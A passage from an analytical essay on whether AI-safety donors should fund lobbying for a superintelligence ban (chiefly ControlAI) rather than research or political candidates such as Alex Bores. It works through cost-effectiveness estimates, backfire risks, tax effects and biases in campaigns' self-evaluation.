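Another reader asked how many meetings ControlAI's third, fourth and fifth American employees would get. Miotti replied that he expected each to do at least as well as earlier staff had at the same stage, and probably better. New staff have a tested briefing and a list of supporters to show. ControlAI's early recruits had little policy experience and no insider contacts, so the results in Canada, where one such employee won over 40 supporters, are good evidence that the method can be taught.

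Even if new employees are as skilled as the first, they could achieve less, because the eighteenth advocate in Washington has to find members of Congress the other seventeen haven't met. Expanding into new countries avoids this problem for a while, which is one argument for ControlAI's plan to work throughout the G7. A critic of that plan thought at least 90 percent of the growth should be in the United States, because members of Congress pay little attention to what other countries do about AI. ControlAI replied that a treaty needs several countries to champion it, and that nobody knows in advance which will.

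A bigger campaign might also provoke the AI companies to spend more against it. One author thought this would make little difference because the industry already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on influence. ControlAI could grow a hundredfold, while the industry would have to spend at least $10 billion to do the same. But companies don't need to match ControlAI's growth, since blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one.

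### How a campaign could raise the risk

So far the calculation has left out H, the expected harm. Critics of ControlAI's plan worry most that warning governments about superintelligence will make them want it. One reader argued that this has already happened with businesspeople. Elon Musk heard that AI might be an existential danger and helped to found OpenAI, and worries about safety also contributed to Anthropic's founding. Politicians compete for power, so if campaigners persuade them that AI could be a decisive weapon, they may start a military race. The reader wanted a movement that draws its strength from the public and can overrule leaders, instead of one that tries to persuade them.

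In reply, ControlAI said it thought the founders of AI companies had mostly done what their careers had prepared them to do, Sam Altman as an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei as an AI researcher. It added that decisions in a democracy involve many more people, which should favour caution if those people understand the danger, and that telling leaders superintelligence would escape its makers' control gives them no reason to build it. Another supporter of the plan pointed to politicians' success in limiting nuclear weapons, and a critic responded that politicians had also created them.

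How much ControlAI could add to this danger depends on what governments already know. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the bills introduced in Britain and the United States by September, neither of which existed when ControlAI made its estimate. Governments that already see AI as a strategic technology are less likely to start racing because of a briefing. They are also less likely to need one to learn about the dangers of AI, so the campaign's possible benefit shrinks along with its possible harm.

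One of the authors went further and argued that there is little point in weighing good effects against bad ones. In this author's view, everyone will almost certainly die without a global ban, and a ban is impossible without mass awareness, so campaigners have to raise awareness whatever the side effects. This follows if the risk is already close to 100 percent, because nothing could then raise it much. At Greenblatt's 45 percent, the risk could still rise by up to 55 percentage points.

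Partisanship is a more ordinary danger. The American bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are both on the left. One petition for it, *Congress*, comes from the environmental group Food & Water Watch and appears on the campaign site of the liberal outlet Daily Kos. Such groups can bring many supporters, but Republicans may come to see a ban as a left-wing cause. ControlAI tries to prevent this by talking only about extinction and recruiting from every party. Miotti and colleagues cite environmentalism as a warning. In their view, it became tied to other causes and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

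ControlAI also says that a vague dislike of AI can be "actively harmful", since it leads to weak and unfocused policies. Its own advertising risks creating that dislike. Many people who see a short advert about extinction will remember only that AI is frightening, and ControlAI can't control which policies they go on to support.

The policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but worries that governments will act too early and lock in bad rules. Defenders of advocacy reply that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a flawed law. But their argument holds only if the law reduces the risk, and a badly designed law could raise it.

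Even a successful ban could do harm if it later collapsed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that chips would keep accumulating during a pause, so companies that resumed racing might have ten or even a hundred times their earlier computing power. The race would then be faster, with less time to notice mistakes. Plan A is meant to prevent this by having the United States and China build new data centres where the other could seize them or force their destruction if the agreement failed. A ban would need a similar safeguard, or a limit on making chips.

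### When harm changes the sign

Most of these dangers arise when a campaign gets attention but fails to get a good ban. In ControlAI's list, that means passing the first four barriers and failing at the fifth or sixth. The table compares three sets of guesses about the barriers, including the uneven set from earlier that gives a 1.2 percent chance of a ban. It uses Greenblatt's original figures for the benefit.

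| | 68% at each barrier | 50% at each barrier | Uneven guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban | 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Chance that the issue becomes prominent without a ban | 11.5% | 4.7% | 14% |
| Expected benefit from the ban (points) | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average rise in risk, in the cases without a ban, that would cancel the benefit (points) | 33 | 13 | 3.3 |

Someone who accepts ControlAI's 10 percent has little reason to worry that the campaign would do more harm than good. For that to happen, the attention it draws would have to raise the risk of a takeover by 33 points on average, from 45 to 78 percent. With the uneven guesses, a rise from 45 to just over 48 percent would be enough, and a government that responded to the warnings by speeding up a military AI programme could plausibly raise the risk that much.

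But attention without a ban could also lower the risk, and ControlAI's estimate leaves this out too. Lifland puts the risk of a takeover at 55 percent if the United States slows AI down with domestic regulation and measures like export controls, compared with 75 percent in an all-out race. On his figures and the uneven guesses, the ban contributes about 0.6 points of expected risk reduction. If the attention led to such regulation in a quarter of the cases without a ban, that would add another 0.7 points, and more than half of the campaign's value would come from cases where no ban passed.

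ControlAI would probably reject this, because it regards half-measures as nearly worthless. Greenblatt thinks that even partial or badly implemented versions of Plan A would help, and that pushing for something like it is worthwhile even though it is unlikely to happen. If he is right, a donor who thinks the 10 percent estimate is far too high could still have a good reason to fund the campaign.

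## Comparing lobbying with research and elections

A donor who had a reliable estimate of what lobbying achieves would still need estimates for the alternatives. Donors can compare health charities by years of healthy life saved per dollar, but nobody has a unit like that for AI risk. Technical researchers produce papers and methods, policy researchers produce proposals, and lobbyists produce commitments and occasionally bills. To estimate how much any of these reduces risk, a donor needs a view of how AI development will go.

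Suppose, for illustration, that $1 million of technical research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 in 100,000 if AI companies will adopt good safety methods voluntarily, but by only 1 in 100,000 if they won't. Suppose also that $1 million of lobbying lowers it by 2 in 100,000 if they will and by 5 in 100,000 if they won't. Research then reduces more expected risk per dollar if the chance of voluntary adoption is above one in three, and lobbying reduces more if it is below that. Two donors who agree about the quality of every researcher and lobbyist could therefore still make different choices because they disagree about how likely voluntary adoption is.

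The comparison also depends on how soon one expects AI to transform society. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2025, favours advocacy partly because policy research works best over ten or twenty years, and transformative AI may arrive sooner. But a treaty can also take more than ten years, so an early arrival would weaken the case for slow advocacy as well as slow research.

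### Counting advocates and dollars

Advocates often begin their case by pointing out how few of them there are. In 2025 Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers in American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and classified people mostly by job title, so a "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. The count left out technical researchers, government employees and several borderline groups, which the table adds back one at a time.

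| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's own staff of 10 as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British organisations | 4.8 |
| Treat a tenth of researchers' time as advocacy, at half the usual effectiveness | 2.8 |

The ratio stays at roughly three or four to one under all of these changes. Outsiders can't easily check the classifications, though, because Green-Lowe shares the list of names only on request. The number of people who lobby Congress must be well below 56, since the advocates include press and communications staff.

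The funding estimate is much less certain. A former CAIP employee reviewed AI safety funders' public grant lists and found that less than 2 percent of the money went to direct advocacy, mainly by 501(c)(4) groups. Funders don't publish all their political grants, so the employee widened the estimate to between 1 and 15 percent. The "under 3 percent" figure comes from someone familiar with the field's finances, whose best guess was 2.5 percent. Total funding is also a guess, about $800 million a year from a range of $400 million to $2 billion, and 2.5 percent of that is $20 million. This is at least consistent with the staff count, because 56 advocates at $250,000 each would cost $14 million a year.

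The summary of Dickens's review puts funding for implementing safety measures below 10 percent of research funding, which seems to support this. But Rethink Priorities, which prepared the summary, describes the figure as a quick estimate, and Dickens acknowledges not having seriously tried to measure the split. Grant counts can also easily miss relevant grants. One tally of Coefficient Giving's 158 AI grants in 2025 searched for the word "policy" and found only three policy grants, but a reader quickly named five more large grants for governance work and journalism.

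The shares are also out of date. Public First Action, the campaign group Anthropic helped fund, has since said it raised $80 million, four times the estimate for a full year of advocacy. If the group spent all of that in one year and other spending stayed the same, advocacy's share would rise to about 11 percent. But much of the new money goes to elections, so lobbying about superintelligence may still be as small a share as before.

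A small share suggests a high return only if extra money achieves less and less as a field grows. The simplest version of this idea is that every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, which gives:

```
value of the next dollar = k ÷ S
```

S is current spending, and k measures how much good a given percentage increase does. With $780 million going to other work and $20 million to advocacy, the next dollar of advocacy does 39 times as much good if k is the same for both. If advocacy's k is a fortieth as large, the other work is slightly better. The funding share provides no information about k, so low spending on advocacy is not enough reason to fund more of it.

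Green-Lowe offers a reason to expect a high return from lobbying. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors, who are very useful to a crew of 1,000 carpenters but nearly useless to one carpenter working alone. In this view, only governments can change AI companies' incentives directly, and advocates persuade governments. Drafters write the texts that advocates promote, other researchers comment on those texts, and theorists supply the commentators with concepts. Theorists have hardly anyone to help because there are so few advocates.

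But research can also reach people who aren't advocates. AI companies, regulators and governors can use the same paper, and an academic report shaped California's SB 53. Retraining researchers is also a problem. Green-Lowe wants as many academic researchers as possible to move into advocacy, but also says the best advocates are usually extroverts and few researchers share their talents. Moving a good researcher into advocacy could therefore lose more than it gains.

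### Why funders hold back

Funders may be wrong to give little to advocacy, or they may have good reasons to think its k is low. They have published few of their reasons, so most are known only through grant applicants.

In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI was good or bad. By 2023, he could list policies that he tentatively thought "would increase the odds of good outcomes from transformative AI". Green-Lowe replied in 2025 that it was too late to be tentative, because experts understood why AI systems might seek power. He also argued that audits or whistleblower protections would clearly be better than no rules. That is a good argument for modest laws, but it doesn't settle whether to campaign for a ban.

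One further worry the former CAIP employee heard was that advocacy groups "take up too much oxygen", meaning that a weak group uses up time legislators would have given to a better one. The employee answered that meetings also create interest. Bill Foster, a member of Congress, came to a CAIP demonstration of AI's dangers and has since attended other groups' events, though he may already have been interested.

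The other worry was that advocacy can backfire, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. Advocates answer that AI will become a political issue with or without them. Dickens adds that anyone who wants a law has to take this risk at some point, and is reassured by evidence that peaceful protests increase public support. Dickens reasons that if protests don't backfire, quieter advocacy probably doesn't either. But lobbying can backfire in a way that protests can't, because a lobbyist can write a bad clause into a bill.

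Advocates disagree about how much harm a bad clause would do. Dickens isn't very worried, because legislators can pass a better law later, and a brief look at history suggested that weak rules lead to stronger ones more often than not. The former CAIP employee thinks federal laws are hard to remove, since Congress has fully repealed fewer than one per two-year term on average. They suggest giving a risky law an expiry date. Both could be right, because amending a law is easier than repealing it. An expiry date would also end a good law unless Congress renewed it.

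Some funders doubted CAIP itself because it had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding members in disagreements over strategy. After hearing this from several people who knew the funding world, the former employee stopped believing that funders broadly oppose advocacy and concluded that they hold it to a very high standard. Funders' grants fit that conclusion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP and others, and Coefficient Giving gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. However, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, doesn't fund 501(c)(4) work.

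Advocates also suspect that funders prefer the kind of work they know. The former employee estimates that the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. That could bias them towards research, but it could equally mean that they are better at picking good research than good advocacy. In that case, their research grants would achieve more per dollar than their advocacy grants, even if advocacy had more potential.

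### Methods without laws, laws without methods

Another argument for lobbying is that companies won't use further research, since they don't use what researchers have already found. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, once thought that keeping AI systems from turning against their makers would take fundamental new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with much of the problem, but is far more doubtful than before that companies will find the time or the will to adopt them.

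SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, gives its highest overall score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 59 percent. A law requiring those practices could in principle close that gap without new research. The other 41 points depend on practices that no company follows yet, some of which researchers may still have to develop.

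This is why supporters of research reply that a law needs methods to require. If a legislature orders companies to prove that their systems are safe before anyone knows how, regulators will have no good way to judge the proof. When each side needs the other, the better buy depends on how much of each already exists. Suppose that:

```
risk reduction = 20 points × M × L
```

M is the share of the necessary safety methods that researchers have developed, and L is the chance that a law makes companies use them. Suppose $10 million can raise either M by 5 percentage points or L by 2.

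| Methods developed (M) | Chance of a law (L) | $10 million of research adds (points) | $10 million of lobbying adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The top row matches the view of people who say that good methods exist but aren't being used. In that row, lobbying does three times as much as research. In the bottom row, a law is likely but there is little to enforce, and research does more than seven times as much as lobbying.

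The formula assumes that companies never use the methods without a law. If there is a 30 percent chance that they would, the ranking in the top row reverses, with research adding 0.37 points and lobbying 0.22, because research then helps even if no law passes and a law makes less difference. Green-Lowe argues that governance ideas need promoting because companies resist them, whereas affordable technical methods spread by themselves because every developer wants reliable AI. If that is true of technical methods, it strengthens the case for paying researchers to develop more of them.

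A ban on superintelligence fits the formula less well, because a company can obey it without any new safety methods. Governments would instead need ways to enforce it, such as detecting secret data centres. Safety research is partly a substitute for the ban, because the more likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, the less a ban would lower the risk. But if a ban is meant to gain time, as in Greenblatt's Plan A, much of its value depends on what researchers do with that time.

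### Research years and viewer-minutes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to create a common unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), for programmes that train safety researchers. One QARY is the work a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their career, does today in 2,000 hours on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten scientist-years and a PhD student's as a tenth of one.

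The model adds up participants' expected QARYs over their careers, with and without the programme, and takes the difference. In its simplest example, a $200,000 programme trains ten undergraduates who would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years:

```
10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million
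```

The full model also allows for ability, the relevance of the research, people leaving the field, and the lower value of research done later.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student, funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
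| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Outstanding scientist, funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

The best programme appears 70 times as cost-effective as the worst, but this depends heavily on guesses. The estimate of 84 QARYs for one year of the scientist's work assumes ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the modellers had assumed three times for each, the estimate would be about 8. Their estimate for undergraduate stipends was 18,000 QARYs per $1 million before they adjusted for timing and careers, and 340 afterwards. The Center for AI Safety called its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the Atlas numbers with that programme's key organisers. It had already discontinued the summer course, so the model is now more useful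 as an example of a method than for deciding where to donate.

QARYs are a poor measure of lobbying, because a law produces them only if it leads to more research. If lobbyists won an effective ban on superintelligence, it would produce no QARYs, while $50 million of government money for safety research would produce 8,500 at the outstanding scientist's rate.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared people who make videos about AI safety by how much attention they get for each dollar. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing its calculations.) The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

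```
views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm
```

Qa is the importance of the audience, where an average person counts as 1. Qf is how well the video conveys something important, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. Costs include the value of creators' unpaid time, minus any income from adverts and sponsors.

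Good channels produced 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes from people paid the world's average income to watch, and about 8 from a Super Bowl advert. Even the countable inputs were hard to get right. One creator objected that the viewing figures were wrong by a factor of ten and that the cost was $8,000 instead of $24,000, which moved the result from 18 to 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch insisted on a cost of about $26,000, including unpaid work, which would lower the result to about 120.

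Abramovitch and Chen planned to extend their comparisons to lobbying, and ControlAI's British briefings make it possible to try this. On the earlier estimates, a 45-minute briefing costs about $3,300 to $16,300, at $1.30 to the pound. To match a channel that gets 150 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, a minute with a legislator would have to be worth 11,000 to 54,000 minutes with an average viewer.

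That isn't absurd, since an MP represents roughly 100,000 people, and Abramovitch and Chen suggest that Qa could be as high as one billion if the US President were the only viewer. But the answer now depends almost entirely on one guessed weight. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* proposes additional criteria even for comparing one video maker with another. Lobbying would need still more criteria, because ControlAI briefs legislators to get them to act, and minutes of attention don't measure whether they do.

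### What a gift costs the donor

A comparison per dollar also has to allow for tax, since gifts to candidates, like those to lobbying groups, aren't deductible. From 2026, American donors can't deduct the part of their charitable giving that falls below 0.5 percent of their income, and the top rate of relief is 35 percent. For a donor with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift to a research charity therefore costs:

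```
$1,000,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750
```

The donor could give about $659,000 to a lobbying group at the same personal cost. So a dollar of lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to be the better choice. Advocates claim much larger differences than that. The required multiple doubles to 3 if the donor's employer matches gifts to charities but not to lobbying groups, and savings on state tax or on gifts of shares can raise it further. A smaller gift may cost the donor the same either way. For example, someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 can't deduct any of it.

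### Donating to candidates

Some donors think that elections are a better use of political money than lobbying. In October 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, wrote in a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that some donations to politicians and to political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s". Stein-Perlman didn't name the opportunities or explain the estimate, but invited people who could give at least $20,000 to ask privately.

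Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) gives much more of its reasoning. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote a law requiring the developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents. When Bores announced his run for Congress, Neyman estimated that Bores had a 20 percent chance of winning and that every $85,000 donated that day would raise that chance by one percentage point.

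Neyman's estimate starts with a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and a guess that $300 of advertising wins one more vote. Neyman assumed that money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because early fundraising attracts endorsements, and reduced the estimate by 10 percent in case the donations provoked the technology industry into spending more.

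```
1,000 votes × $300 = $300,000, for 1.6 points
$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $188,000 per point
$188,000 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $83,000 per point
```

The value of a win is much harder to estimate. Neyman thinks that wise instead of unwise American decisions on AI would change the risk of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. Neyman doubles the result because Bores might later reach a more powerful post, such as a place in the cabinet:

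```
5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000
```

At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, a whole seat costs $8.5 million, which works out to about 0.0024 percentage points of risk reduction per $1 million. The lobbying estimate based on ControlAI's 10 percent chance of a ban was 0.025 points per $1 million. Taken literally, these figures make lobbying ten times better than what Neyman called one of the best opportunities available. Stein-Perlman, however, thinks political donations are five times better than lobbying.

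Most of the contradiction comes from different views of how much governments can reduce the risk. The calculation for ControlAI used Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement would lower the risk by 38 points. Replacing the 5 points in Neyman's calculation with 38 raises the value of donating to Bores to 0.018 points per $1 million, close to ControlAI's figure. Comparing one person's estimate for elections with another's for lobbying therefore mostly shows how their assumptions differ.

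Comparisons are more informative when one person makes them between several options. Neyman thought donating to Bores was a better use of money than funding any technical research, partly because billionaires already fund the best research and partly because Bores might bring in about $50 million a year of government money for safety research. Neyman also guessed that $8.5 million could start about ten governance careers, which would probably do substantially less good than Bores in Congress. Neyman thought the next-best political donations were those that build relationships with sitting members of Congress, and that they were two or three times worse than donating to Bores. These donations are the option most like lobbying, and the gap is smaller than Stein-Perlman's factor of five. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Neyman thanks Stein-Perlman for comments.

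Legal limits prevent large funders from filling some of these opportunities, so ordinary donors can still help with their own money. One person could give Bores at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. *Coming around to political donations* points out that most charitable money can't legally go to candidates, including the large sums that Anthropic employees have put into donor-advised funds, which are reserved for charity. Donations to candidates are public, though, and Neyman warned people who might want a federal job that a donation to a Democrat could count against them.

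Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, according to Strauss's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026). His loss doesn't show that Neyman was wrong, because a candidate with a 20 percent chance of winning loses four times out of five.

*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that a group whose donors include OpenAI's president spent $7.6 million against Bores, while groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to support him. Neyman's assumptions imply a price of about $208,000 per point for money given in 2026, so $10 million would have added 48 points. But the estimate was meant only for small gifts, and advertising can't keep working at that rate. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon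 in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees gave Bores $186,000 directly. That was worth about two points at Neyman's early prices, but it was tiny compared with what outside groups went on to spend.

A loss may also do harm that the calculation leaves out. Neyman hoped that a win would encourage other legislators to take on the technology industry. The defeat could discourage them, and Bores warned during the campaign that the spending against him would deter others from regulating AI. But legislators have also seen that a colleague who writes an AI safety law can attract more than $10 million in support.

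Donations can help lobbying even in safe seats. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds* explains that members of Congress who hold these seats still want money because they can pass it to colleagues or to their party and later use the goodwill to win leadership positions. In the CREDO experiment, offices that knew the visitors were donors offered meetings with more senior people. Lobbying is also still needed after a sympathetic candidate wins an election. Neyman hoped Bores would sponsor a major AI safety bill, but even if Bores had won the seat, somebody would have had to persuade a majority of Congress to vote for it.

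## Biases when campaigns evaluate themselves

Most of the numbers that donors can use to judge AI lobbying come from the lobbyists or people close to them, who can be honest and still produce figures that are too high.

### Evaluators with a stake in the result

lgonza's comparison of British campaigns is the nearest thing to an outside evaluation of ControlAI, and it isn't very far outside. Besides belonging to a group that ControlAI staff helped found, lgonza and a co-author took their data on ControlAI from its impact report, its website and its staff, and let ControlAI comment on the draft. They say this at the top of the post, which is to their credit, and invite readers to criticise the work.

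Research on school programmes gives some idea of how much an evaluator's ties to a programme can affect the results. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same programmes. When a programme's developer had conducted or paid for the study, the average effect was 1.7 times as large as in independent studies. Part of the reason may be that developers can leave disappointing results unpublished, whereas independent researchers usually have to give their funder a report whatever they find.

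Other evidence is weaker. *School-Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, a systematic review, reports that independent evaluators found the smallest effects, at 0.055 of a standard deviation, not distinguishable from zero. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* cites a review in which evaluators with a likely conflict of interest reported larger effects, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Such differences don't necessarily reflect bias, because developers may deliver their own programme more carefully than other people do.

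If advocates overstate their effects by the same factor of 1.7, ControlAI's 10 percent chance of winning a ban becomes about 6 percent. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate. But advocates could exaggerate more than the developers of school programs, who have to work with test scores, because no such data limit a guess about a treaty.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran experiments with advisers who earned more when the people they advised overestimated something, such as the value of a jar of coins. People who knew about the conflict still trusted the advice too much. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because some advisers felt they had given fair warning, or exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice.

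Later experimenters found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or could be punished. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that advisers' lies were unrealistically easy to detect in those experiments. They argue that most real-life bias is unintentional and appears where the right answer is uncertain.

lgonza's study is full of uncertain answers. Nobody can prove that "about 3" is the wrong number of advisers, or that ControlAI's request doesn't deserve its "high" rating for difficulty, and lgonza presumably believes both. Not every such decision favoured ControlAI, since choosing successful campaigns as comparators made the test harder. But a reader who has seen the disclosure still has to check each judgement separately, and an invitation to criticise helps only if critics accept it.

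### Choosing measures after seeing the results

A campaign produces dozens of numbers, and its staff usually decide which ones to publish after seeing them. Suppose a campaign has no effect at all, and its staff look at ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking impressive by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is:

```
1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%
```

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured how much selection of this kind can distort a body of evidence on nudges. Nudges are small changes to things like letters and forms that encourage people to do something without forcing them. The paper compared published academic trials with every suitable trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average published nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4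 points in the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

Many of these researchers tested several nudges at once. An earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), found that publication seemed to depend on the nudge with the most statistically significant result. A campaign that tries several tactics and reports on the best one selects its results in a similar way.

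ControlAI says that in February 2026 its one employee in Canada held more meetings with elected representatives than any other lobbyist. This is impressive for one person, but a campaign that reports its best month will seem more productive than it usually is. Similarly, a former CAIP employee points out that Tom Kean Jr., a congressman whom CAIP had endorsed as a candidate, later wrote to the heads of AI companies in language that echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. CAIP may well have influenced the letter. But someone who looks back over 406 meetings and a dozen endorsements for signs of influence will probably find a few, even if CAIP had no influence.

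lgonza also counts only from December 2024, which leaves out the cost of whatever ControlAI learned from its earlier campaigns. ControlAI ran three others between October 2023 and mid-2024, including one against deepfakes.

### Targets that distort the work

ControlAI thinks numerical targets protect against self-deception. It says that managers can give even a new graduate a metric and tell them to "make it go up", with "no danger" that the graduate will misjudge their progress. In its view, most people working on AI risk judge their success by taste, which lets them explain away almost any failure. ControlAI also defines its metrics narrowly. A legislator's public statement counts only if it mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, so staff can't raise the count by getting legislators to talk about job losses.

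The risk of bias is a good reason for campaigns to count something concrete, such as signatures. ControlAI's employees can't convince themselves that someone signed who didn't. But they can count signatures correctly and still be wrong about whether those signatures make a catastrophe less likely.

A target can also steer people towards the wrong work. On the earlier estimate, each British signature took about 1.7 weeks of an adviser's time, so in ten weeks an adviser could get about six signatures or help one MP write a bill. An adviser judged by signatures would do better to pursue the signatures, even though ControlAI's clearest influence has been on the texts of bills and amendments. That adviser would also have a reason to approach members of the devolved legislatures, who have no vote on laws made at Westminster, if those members sign more readily.

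The political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt give more examples in their 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*. Funders like plans with interim goals, such as a number of co-sponsors or a modest first law. But a modest law can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early success can alert the opposition. Tactics also become less effective as more campaigns use them. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that an issue had mass support, but it became nearly useless once every campaign did it. ControlAI's supporters have sent legislators more than 200,000 messages, but that total doesn't show whether anyone read them.

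ControlAI doesn't seem to focus only on its best-known number. If the British list has grown more slowly since December 2025 because staff were working on amendments and bills, they accepted a worse headline figure to do more valuable work. ControlAI has also added a more demanding measure, the number of legislators' public statements, which stood at 21 in Britain in April 2026. Changing measures makes staff less likely to chase an outdated target, but it also gives them more freedom to choose a measure that makes their work look good. The new measure counts any qualifying statement a legislator makes after a ControlAI briefing, whether or not the briefing caused it.

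### Several groups, one outcome

People tend to overestimate their share of joint work, mainly because they remember their own efforts better than anyone else's. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) describes a study that asked people who had co-written psychology articles what percentage of the work they had done themselves. On average, the answers for each article added up to 140 percent.

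People overestimate their own contribution more in larger groups. In another experiment, 339 museum visitors joined random teams of three or six and squeezed a handgrip as many times as they could in a minute. The shares that members claimed for themselves added up to 104 percent in the small teams and 114 percent in the large ones. These totals fell when the experimenters asked people to think about their teammates' contributions first. Vanity is an unlikely explanation, because few people take pride in squeezing a handgrip, and married people overestimate even their share of starting arguments.

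Advocates also have a financial reason to exaggerate. Teles and Schmitt write that no single organisation is ever responsible for a successful campaign, though many will claim to have been decisive. In Canada, ControlAI says that its work "led to" a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, while AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) credits its own emails and meetings for its six invitations to testify. These may have been different hearings, but ControlAI's list of witnesses also includes people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two older AI safety organisations that could each give their own account of how the hearings came about.

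An evaluator can reduce the double counting by asking each group to divide all the credit among everyone involved, then averaging the answers. Suppose a committee holds one hearing after organisation A spent £140,000 lobbying for it and organisation B spent £60,000.

| | A's answer | B's answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share | 70% | 25% | 47.5% |
| B's share | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Everything else | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |

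A claims 70 percent of the credit for the hearing and B claims 60 percent, for a total of 130 percent. A donor who believes both will think that £200,000 paid for 1.3 hearings, at £154,000 each. By the averaged shares, the same money paid for 0.875 of a hearing, or £229,000 per hearing.

| | Cost per hearing, own claim | Cost per hearing, averaged share |
|---|---|---|
| A | £200,000 | £295,000 |
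| B | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Both together | £154,000 | £229,000 |

B costs about half as much per hearing as A under either method, so the double counting hardly affects the choice between them. It matters much more to a donor choosing between lobbying and research, because it makes lobbying as a whole look a third cheaper than it was.

This method is easier to use than the Shapley value, which requires the chance of a hearing under every combination of lobbyists. But a group can raise its share by exaggerating. If A had claimed 90 percent for itself and left 5 percent for B, A's averaged share would have risen to 57.5 percent. Asking about other groups' contributions first should help, as it did in the experiments.

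Asking campaigners to consider what others contributed can also make them less willing to co-operate. *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) found that people who had contributed a lot were less satisfied, and less interested in working together again, after considering the others' work. If two advocacy groups stopped co-operating as a result, the loss could easily outweigh the benefit of a more accurate estimate of each group's contribution.

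### Politeness

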